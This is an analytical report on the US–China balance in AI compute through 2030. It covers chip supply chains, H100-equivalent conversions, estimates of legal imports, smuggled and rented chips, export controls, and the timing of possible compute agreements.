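# The US–China balance in AI compute to 2030 and the timing of agreements to limit it

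## What does it mean to compare two countries' AI compute?

AI compute is the capacity to do the arithmetic that AI requires. Companies use it to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well, and to answer questions with the finished model, which is called inference. Most of this capacity comes from specialized processors called AI accelerators or AI chips. Estimates commonly put US AI compute at around ten times China's, but the ratio varies considerably with what the estimator counts and in which unit.

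### The chip and its suppliers

Running an AI model is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator does this far better than an ordinary processor because it has thousands of simple arithmetic units working at the same time, while an ordinary processor has a modest number of powerful cores for varied tasks. Developers of the most advanced models link tens of thousands of accelerators for one training run.

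The piece of silicon that does the arithmetic is the logic die. Beside it sit stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's numbers and feed them to the die. Die and memory rest on an interposer, a thin slab with dense copper wiring, and manufacturers call the work of joining them packaging. The speed of the die depends heavily on how many transistors fit on it. That in turn depends on lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern onto the silicon, and the finest patterns call for machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Few companies can do any of this at the leading edge, as the research group Epoch AI and its primer, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), set out:

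| Part or step | Main suppliers to US chip designers | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Logic die | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | None likely before the end of 2030 |

A chokepoint is a production step with so few suppliers that their governments can deny it to others. EUV lithography is the clearest example, because only one company makes the machines. SMIC has none, so it prints its finest layers in repeated passes with older equipment, which slows production and raises its cost. In 2026, HBM limits Chinese output more than lithography does.

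Chinese-branded chips can still depend on these foreign suppliers. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, contained logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's shipments are therefore a poor guide to what China could make alone.

### Stock and output, location and use

The compute stock is all the compute installed or accessible at a given date. Compute output is what manufacturers produce or ship in one year. Most published totals for the stock are roughly running sums of past output. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for instance, counts chips that suppliers have delivered and that are ready to install or use, including some that data centers have not yet switched on. It does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

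The stock of AI chips is also very young. According to Epoch AI's hardware research page, *AI chips*, the processing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate indefinitely, the latest year would account for 60% of all the processing power ever sold, and the latest two years for 84%. A lead in output therefore becomes a lead in stock fairly quickly, unless the country behind can get chips from elsewhere.

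Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage over China in AI compute at 9 to 1. These figures are compatible because the first compares the two companies' yearly output and the second compares the compute each country has, which in China's case includes many Nvidia chips. China imported some of these chips legally and got others through smugglers. Chips that Nvidia designed for China made up around 15% of its sales in the periods when US rules allowed their export.

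The comparison also depends on whether compute is assigned to a country by the chips' location, owner or user. Suppose a Singaporean cloud company owns Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center and rents them to a Chinese developer. The compute could be counted as Malaysian, Singaporean or Chinese, and each answer is correct for some purpose. The choice matters in practice because such renting was a main route to advanced chips for Chinese developers before the United States changed its rules in November 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models primarily on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they accessed remotely.

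Published datasets take different sides of this question:

- By location, Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.
- By ownership, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the world's compute among companies, with the warning that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.
- By use, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of what the leading developers have at work, whoever owns it.

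Estimates of smuggling count chips by location, so Epoch AI leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Some comparisons count one country's compute by location and the other's by access. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. This is a sensible way to assess what Chinese developers can do, but it leaves out the large data centers that American cloud companies run abroad.

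### H100-equivalents and precision

Counting chips is the simplest way to compare compute, but it is misleading because chips differ in processing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. That is a gap of about four to one in chips, compared with 25 to one in processing power. Analysts therefore convert each chip into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). The H100 is the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022 and that AI companies used most widely in 2023 and 2024.

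The conversion rests on operations per second, and that speed depends on precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits make for coarser numbers and faster arithmetic. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Chipmakers rate the same chip separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and they often quote a still higher "sparse" rating for data in which many of the numbers are zero. The H100e uses the "dense" rating, without that bonus, at 8 bits:

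H100e = number of chips × (dense 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ dense 8-bit speed of the H100)

The H100's speed on this measure is 1,979 TFLOPS, or trillion operations per second. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), then Huawei's rotating chairman, gave the speed of the company's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, as 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits, or 1,000 TFLOPS. One Ascend 950 is therefore equivalent to about half an H100 (1,000 / 1,979 ≈ 0.51). The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a machine of 8,192 such chips that Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, comes to about 4,100 H100e. The older Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOPS.

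Nvidia's B300 is harder to convert to H100e because its best-known rating, 13.5 PFLOPS, is for 4-bit arithmetic. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit speed makes one B300 worth 6.8 H100s, but this counts a 4-bit operation as equal to an 8-bit one. One correction is to multiply each speed by its number of bits, as US export rules do in a measure called total processing performance. The B300 then scores 54,000 and the H100 about 15,800, a ratio of 3.4. Neither ratio is the B300's value in H100e, which requires the chip's dense 8-bit rating from Nvidia's specifications. That rating is lower than 13.5 PFLOPS, and the halving rule is too rough to estimate it.

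The choice matters because some analysts count in B300-equivalents (B300e). Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300e in 2026. That equals 47 million H100s if each B300 counts as 6.8 H100s, but 23 million if it counts as 3.4. Mixing precisions also distorts comparisons between the countries. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 when both run at 4 bits, but comparing the B300's 4-bit speed with the Ascend's 8-bit speed gives a ratio of 13.5.

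### Processing power and memory bandwidth

A fast logic die is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. The other main measure of an accelerator is therefore memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between the memory and the die each second, and Huawei looks much better on this measure. The table compares the B300 with the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with the faster memory. The per-dollar rows use Epoch AI's rough prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the Ascend, and the Ascend price is an assumption.

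| Measure | Ascend 950DT | B300 | B300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing power, 4-bit | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75× |
| Processing power per dollar, 4-bit | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS | 3.4× |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2× |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | None |

The gap is wider in speed than in bandwidth because chip speed has improved faster. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, a company four years behind Nvidia would trail by a factor of about 7 in speed and about 2.3 in bandwidth. Those gaps are close to the ones in the table, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind.

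Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth is the better measure of a chip depends on the work. Training needs both. In inference, a model first reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer piece by piece, repeatedly fetching its stored numbers from memory, so bandwidth tends to limit its speed. McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that US export controls bar sales to China of chips that exceed a threshold on either measure.

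Neither measure captures how chips perform in practice. The Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H100's processing power on paper, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, cited by McGuire, found that it performs only 60% as well. Nvidia's more mature software probably explains part of the difference. H100e figures therefore probably overstate China's position in training somewhat, but may understate it in inference. They can also miss some of the growth in what chips can do. Epoch AI's index, which adds memory and the links between chips, shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit compute.

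Any figure for a country's compute should include its unit and numerical precision. H100e means dense 8-bit operations unless otherwise stated, and a figure in B300e should also include the conversion rate.

### Export controls and compute agreements

US policy has shaped the Chinese side of all these counts. In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and it has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking tools. It tightened the chip rules in 2023, added HBM in December 2024, and in April 2025 extended the controls to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China. It partly loosened the controls later that year. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. A January 2026 rule implemented this through case-by-case licenses, as IFP's *When Do More AI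 Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) recounts. In November 2026 the government tightened controls again with a rule that, according to Rhodium Group, closes the loophole for renting US chips in data centers abroad.

A compute agreement would be a mutual, checkable commitment by states to limit how much AI compute they hold, build or use for given purposes. Export controls are one-sided, since the United States and its allies impose them and China has promised nothing in return. A cap on holdings would limit the stock of compute, and the parties would have to settle whether a rented chip in Malaysia counts against its host, its owner or its user. A cap on building would limit yearly output, and inspectors could concentrate on a small number of chip and memory plants. A limit on use would leave the chips in place and restrict what operators do with them, for example by capping the compute in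 a single training run. In every case, the parties would need to choose the unit carefully. Under a cap measured in 8-bit operations, a country could still buy chips with faster 4-bit arithmetic or more bandwidth and run more AI than its rival expected.

People disagree about when the United States and China should seek an agreement to limit AI compute. Some argue that they must conclude one before China reaches self-sufficiency, the ability to keep producing AI chips at scale without foreign chips, memory, tools or parts, because Western governments will lose their chokepoints once it does. Others argue that agreement will come more easily near parity, when the two countries have roughly equal usable compute. Parity and self-sufficiency may arrive many years apart.

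## How much AI compute do the United States and China have now?

At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 14 million H100e of AI compute. Chinese companies owned about 1 million, China had about 2 million inside its borders, and Chinese developers could use perhaps 2.8 million, counting chips they rented abroad. The American lead was therefore between about 5 to 1 and 14 to 1, depending on which Chinese total is used. It has probably widened since. A study from December 2026 estimates it at about 8 to 1 when compute is counted by user and 11 to 1 when it is counted by location.

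### What companies own

Chip sales are the best-documented starting point for estimating AI compute. Epoch AI tracks sales by the five largest designers of AI accelerators (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), mostly through company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their cumulative sales at about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier.

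Not all of those chips were running. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, reported in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware. If that delay is typical, the world had about 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025; with a six-month delay, it had about 12 million. The same delay in both countries would reduce the American total by a larger share, because the American stock is growing faster, so the US–China ratio is probably a little lower for running chips than for chips sold.

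Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or slightly more than 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 5 million H100e, mostly in TPUs, which are chips it designed itself. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total, or about 14 million H100e. That is almost 14 times what Chinese companies owned, without counting any other American owners.

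The Chinese figure is deliberately conservative. It covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought legally, and excludes smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips designed by smaller Chinese companies. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap, since that would take millions of chips.

### What Chinese developers can use

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, has made the fullest attempt to fill in the missing parts. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China got through each route. The last column below shows how China's share of the 20 million H100e rises as each route is added.

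| Route | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e | China's running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 14% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 14% |

The first two rows are fairly reliable. About 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of the legal purchases when measured in H100e, a unit that ignores the H20's high memory bandwidth. Among the Chinese designers, Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e and nine smaller companies for the other 200,000. The legal purchases and the Huawei chips together come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the world total. This is consistent with Epoch AI's "just over 5%", but the agreement does not confirm much because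 ChinaTalk took most of these numbers from Epoch AI.

More than half of the 2.8 million comes from the last two routes, which are much less certain. Both medians come from simulations that draw random values from assumed ranges, and a single news story can change them. When US authorities alleged that Supermicro executives had plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, the median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

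A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its existing models. Corvino also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e, and the two writers compared results only after finishing. The agreement is some reassurance, but it could easily be luck, because ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within an order of magnitude.

Other work suggests that the amount of smuggling is uncertain enough to change estimates of China's total compute substantially. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and describes the median as roughly a third of China's total. That implies about 2 million H100e in China, close to the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's first three rows. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts'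 worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so at the same ratio 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100e. That is about double Epoch AI's median and would raise China's total to around 2.7 million H100e, though the figure from *No Red Flags* may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Sources also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel long distances. This objection seems weak, since a training run exchanges most of its data within one data center. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their best models on rented chips.

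### Why the ratios differ

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026) puts the US lead at about 11 to 1 counting chips by location, 8.1 to 1 counting them by the user's home country, and 10 to 1 comparing the top five developers on each side. The table shows the first two ratios beside the older counts. In the rows based on location and access, the American figure is the 20 million H100e multiplied by Epoch AI's 72% share.

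| Count | What counts as Chinese | China, H100e | US, H100e | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, except smuggled ones | Just over 1 million | 14.2 million (five companies) | Almost 14 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, chips since 2022 | Chips in China | About 2 million | 14.4 million | 7 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk, around the end of 2025 | Chips in China or rented abroad | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 14.4 million | 5 to 1 (3 to 8) |
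| Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | Chips in China | Ratio only | Ratio only | 11 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | Chips with users based in China | Ratio only | Ratio only | 8.1 to 1 |

Timing probably explains much of the difference between the 7 to 1 and 11 to 1 ratios by location. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected spending growth to double or triple the world's compute over the year, which would mean 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast implies slightly less. Cottier and Bye (2026) rate Nvidia's B300 at about 2.5 H100e in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. At that rate, IFP's 6.89 million B300e are worth about 17 million H100e, which would bring the world total to just under 40 million.

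If the United States kept its 72% share, it would now have between 27 and 43 million H100e. Huawei's expected 1.5 million accelerators for 2026 would add only 0.8 to 1.1 million H100e, depending on the mix of older and newer chips. That would bring the compute inside China to about 3 million H100e and the ratio to between 9 and 14 to 1. This rough estimate leaves out any chips China imported or smuggled in during 2026, which would lower the ratio. But it shows that 7 to 1 and 11 to 1 can both be about right for their dates.

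Pilz and Khan's two ratios differ mostly because of rented chips, which they assign to China when counting by user. If the American total were the same in both counts, counting by user would make China's total about 36% larger (11 / 8.1 ≈ 1.36). In ChinaTalk's count, rented chips add 56% to the compute inside China. ChinaTalk's ratio of 5 to 1 is therefore lower partly because of its date and partly, it seems, because ChinaTalk assumes more renting.

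Older comparisons often put the American lead at 5 to 1. One source of that figure is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15%. The dataset includes only systems that the researchers could find, and many date from years when the American lead was smaller. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charts Epoch AI's data on such systems, warns that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque. Missing American systems would have the opposite effect and understate the American share.

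Spending provides a rough check that does not depend on counting chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China's AI buildout is 15–20% the size of American investment, which means the United States spends about 5 to 7 times as much. It projects that Chinese capital spending on AI will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan, or $139 billion. The American lead in new compute could be larger than the lead in spending, because Huawei chips provide much less processing power per dollar than Nvidia chips.

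### Compute at the leading developers

National totals include a great deal of compute that has little to do with the most advanced models. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five American developers with the most compute were using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

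| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI bases its OpenAI estimate on the data center power that OpenAI has disclosed, which it converts into chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia models. The ranges are wider for Google DeepMind and Meta because outsiders do not know how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses.

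OpenAI alone was using about as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates for all of China. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. If Pilz and Khan's ratio of 10 to 1 already held at that date, the top five Chinese developers had around 600,000 H100e in total, about as much as SpaceXAI alone.

This comparison is the most relevant to who can train the strongest models now. National totals are a better guide to what a government could do in an emergency, since it could in principle move chips from other uses to its best developers. Those totals put the American lead in roughly the same range.

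### China's official figures

A Chinese state institute has credited China with 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" and the United States with 31%. In Chinese statistics, the term covers the capacity of servers that contain AI accelerators, but not ordinary servers or scientific supercomputers. Epoch AI appears to measure the same thing but does not put China ahead.

The two agree on China's total. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure of 788 EFLOPS (788 million TFLOPS) in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025, released at the China Computing Power Conference. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 800,000 H100e. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. If that is also a 16-bit figure, it equals 1.6 million H100e, a little less than ChinaTalk's count of the chips inside China.

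The disagreement must be about how much compute other countries have. If China's official total of 800,000 H100e in mid-2025 were 39% of the world's compute, the world would have had about 2 million H100e, and the United States about 640,000. But Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had already sold nearly 7 million by the end of 2024. China's official total would be at most 12% of that.

A statistic based on servers could easily miss this much American compute. The roughly 4.4 million legally imported and Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's count are worth only 1.36 million H100e, or 0.31 each, so multiplying the number of AI servers in each country by a world average speed would greatly overstate China's share. A count of ordinary server sales would also omit most of Google's compute, because Google puts its TPUs in its own data centers. A figure that is a year or two old would overstate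 China's share of the world total too, because that share has been falling. The 39% is probably closer to a share of machines than to a share of processing power, and it should not go into a table with the H100e counts.

China also looks much stronger in data centers than in chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and puts their capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts for the United States at the end of 2026. The US lead on this measure is only 2.3 to 1, but the figures include data centers that hold no AI chips. Total data center capacity is a simpler quantity than AI compute, yet published estimates for China still differ by a factor of 15.

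### Huawei's Horinger site from above

Satellite images provide a check that doesn't depend on sales figures. Cottier and Bye used them to study Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They identified the cooling units on and around each building and estimated how much heat the units could remove. Because AI chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, this gave them an estimate of the power available to the computers inside.

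Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* excludes one of the campus's three zones because its buildings have too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The four finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI judges that three of them are running, because images show colored traces from turning fans on some of their cooling towers, as well as water vapor or parked cars at individual buildings. After allowing for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area, Epoch AI estimates that the three buildings draw 170 megawatts.

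Cottier and Bye then worked out which chips use this power. They assumed that Huawei installs its chips four months after selling them, and looked up which models it was selling at the time. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, worth 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That gives Horinger about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or about 12% at the top of the range.

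The check is only partly independent, because the chip types come from the same sales data as the national counts. Changing the assumed chip types changes the result. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the estimate for Horinger fell from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e in November 2026, when Epoch AI lowered its power figure and replaced some of the assumed 910Cs with 910Bs. Overhead images don't show whether chips are in use, or whether they are used for training or inference. They also don't show which chips are in a rack, and the cooling towers would look much the same if Huawei had filled a building with smuggled Nvidia chips.

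Power is also a poor measure of compute when the chips differ this much. Horinger gets about 480 H100e per megawatt, while OpenAI had about 900 at the end of 2025, so comparing them by electricity alone would overstate Horinger's compute relative to OpenAI's by a factor of nearly two.

The 14 to 1 ratio between these two sites does not confirm the similar national ratio by ownership, because the size of one site is weak evidence of how many others there are. The 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China would fill about 22 campuses of Horinger's present size, but Cottier and Bye searched broadly and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Unless the national counts are far too high, most of China's compute is in smaller data centers or in large ones that nobody outside China has identified.

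## How much of China's compute comes from abroad?

Based on ChinaTalk's estimates, about two-thirds of the AI compute available to Chinese developers at the end of 2025 came from abroad. Developers rented the largest part from data centers outside China. The rest was split about evenly between chips that Chinese companies bought legally and chips that were smuggled in. Foreign chips provided about half of the compute inside China. Both shares count Huawei's chips as Chinese, although many contain foreign memory and dies.

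Two of these three channels narrowed in November 2026. Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China, and the United States began requiring licenses for data centers abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

### Legal imports

Nvidia has twice redesigned its chips for China to fit tighter US rules. After the controls of October 2022 it sold the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The United States banned those as well in October 2023. Nvidia then made the H20, which has only about 15% of the H200's processing power but a lot of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk estimates what Chinese customers bought:

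| Chip | Period of legal sales | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 2024 to April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

For inference, ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100.

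Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted exports of the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then limited H20 imports.

The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20. IFP rated it almost six times as powerful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), capped H200 exports at half the volume that Nvidia shipped to American customers, which IFP estimated would allow between 787,000 and one million chips. At one H100e each, one million H200s would have increased the compute then in China by about half. Licenses also reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 chips, according to King's *How much US compute is China renting from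 the cloud?* (2026).

Exporters also had to certify that sales to China would not reduce the supply for American customers. IFP argued that newly made H200s would almost certainly fail this test, because they use scarce memory and factory capacity that would otherwise go into better chips for Americans. It estimated that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Strictly applied, the rule would therefore have limited exports to chips Nvidia had already made. Nvidia had at most about 950,000 of these in March 2026.

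By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips, at around $27,000 each. The Chinese government was slower to approve the imports, and in early March Nvidia reportedly halted production for China while it waited. Later that month Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had secured approvals and would restart production.

Actual sales were far smaller than the orders. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026, then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. Nvidia's interim chief executive did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips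 to China*, 2026), so it is unclear which government, if either, was responsible.

The episode undermined at least one careful forecast. Erich Grunewald, who had earlier co-written an estimate of chip smuggling, expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300e in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legal H200s and about 25% Huawei chips. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories had made illegally through proxies. The table converts the forecast at 2.5 H100e per B300, the rate Cottier and Bye use.

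| Source of new compute | Grunewald's forecast for 2026, H100e | Later evidence, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 480,000 | About 89,000 in one quarter |
| Huawei chips | 200,000 | 0.8–1.1 million expected for the year |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | 120,000 | No estimate yet |

The H200 figure leaves out sales from earlier in the year. If Nvidia had sold at the same rate from mid-March to the end of October, it would have shipped about 220,000 H200s, less than half what Grunewald expected. The larger error may be in the second row, where the later figure comes from Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output. If that forecast is right, legal H200s will make up less than a fifth of the compute China acquires in 2026, and Huawei chips will make up most of it.

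### Smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways, one using evidence of diversion from the legitimate supply chain and the other using evidence of resale in China. Both methods should give the same total, because a smuggled chip has to be diverted and then sold to a user.

The diversion estimate starts from a database of indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers seemed to hold about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips than it had imported, a difference of about 111,000 H100e.

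Epoch AI then reduced the total because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, although other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the chips arrived. Epoch AI next scaled up the reduced total to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators find about 25% of diverted chips, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. A 25% discovery rate multiplies the reduced total by four.

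This detection rate affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, but it rests mostly on analogies with other crimes rather than data on chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. Those crimes seem a better comparison than drug smuggling.

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers of smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters found more than 70 distributors in one 2024 investigation and nearly 100 in another, so Epoch assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumes each sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for April to July 2025, when the H20 was off the market and demand for smuggled chips rose. It also assumes about 82% of smuggled chips pass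 through these sellers, and scales the result up to include the rest.

| Estimate, through 2025 | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined median is not nearer to 530,000 than to 700,000, even though Epoch AI gave more weight to diversion, because of how it combined the two simulations. Each simulation produces thousands of random results, most of them moderate and a few very high, and Epoch AI averaged the results of one with those of the other. A single very high result pulls up the average it enters, which raises the median of the averages.

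Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, because an extreme result in one simulation rarely coincides with an extreme result in the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent. But both estimates depend on what journalists and prosecutors found, and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is likely somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of the compute in China.

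ChinaTalk's lower median of 452,000 H100e is not fully independent of Epoch AI's estimate. It builds on an estimate for 2024 by Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's resale model follows the same work. The two estimates are also closer in the number of chips (378,000 and 466,000) than in H100e. Much of the remaining difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, which are much faster than the H100. Reporting from inside China and the Supermicro indictment both support the view that these newer chips made up a large share.

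Customs records provide another check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers with the same value per H100e as those in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

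The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods only passing through a port. But it does make it less likely that the alleged cases are mostly false. The 180,000 H100e can't simply be added to the other evidence, because Megaspeed's data centers were in Malaysia and both figures may include some of the same chips. The records also don't help much in choosing between 300,000 and 1.6 million, since they cover one country and only the shipments that Chinese customs recorded.

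### Remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad legally. The US government decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy B200s could therefore rent thousands of them. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 37,500 H100e.

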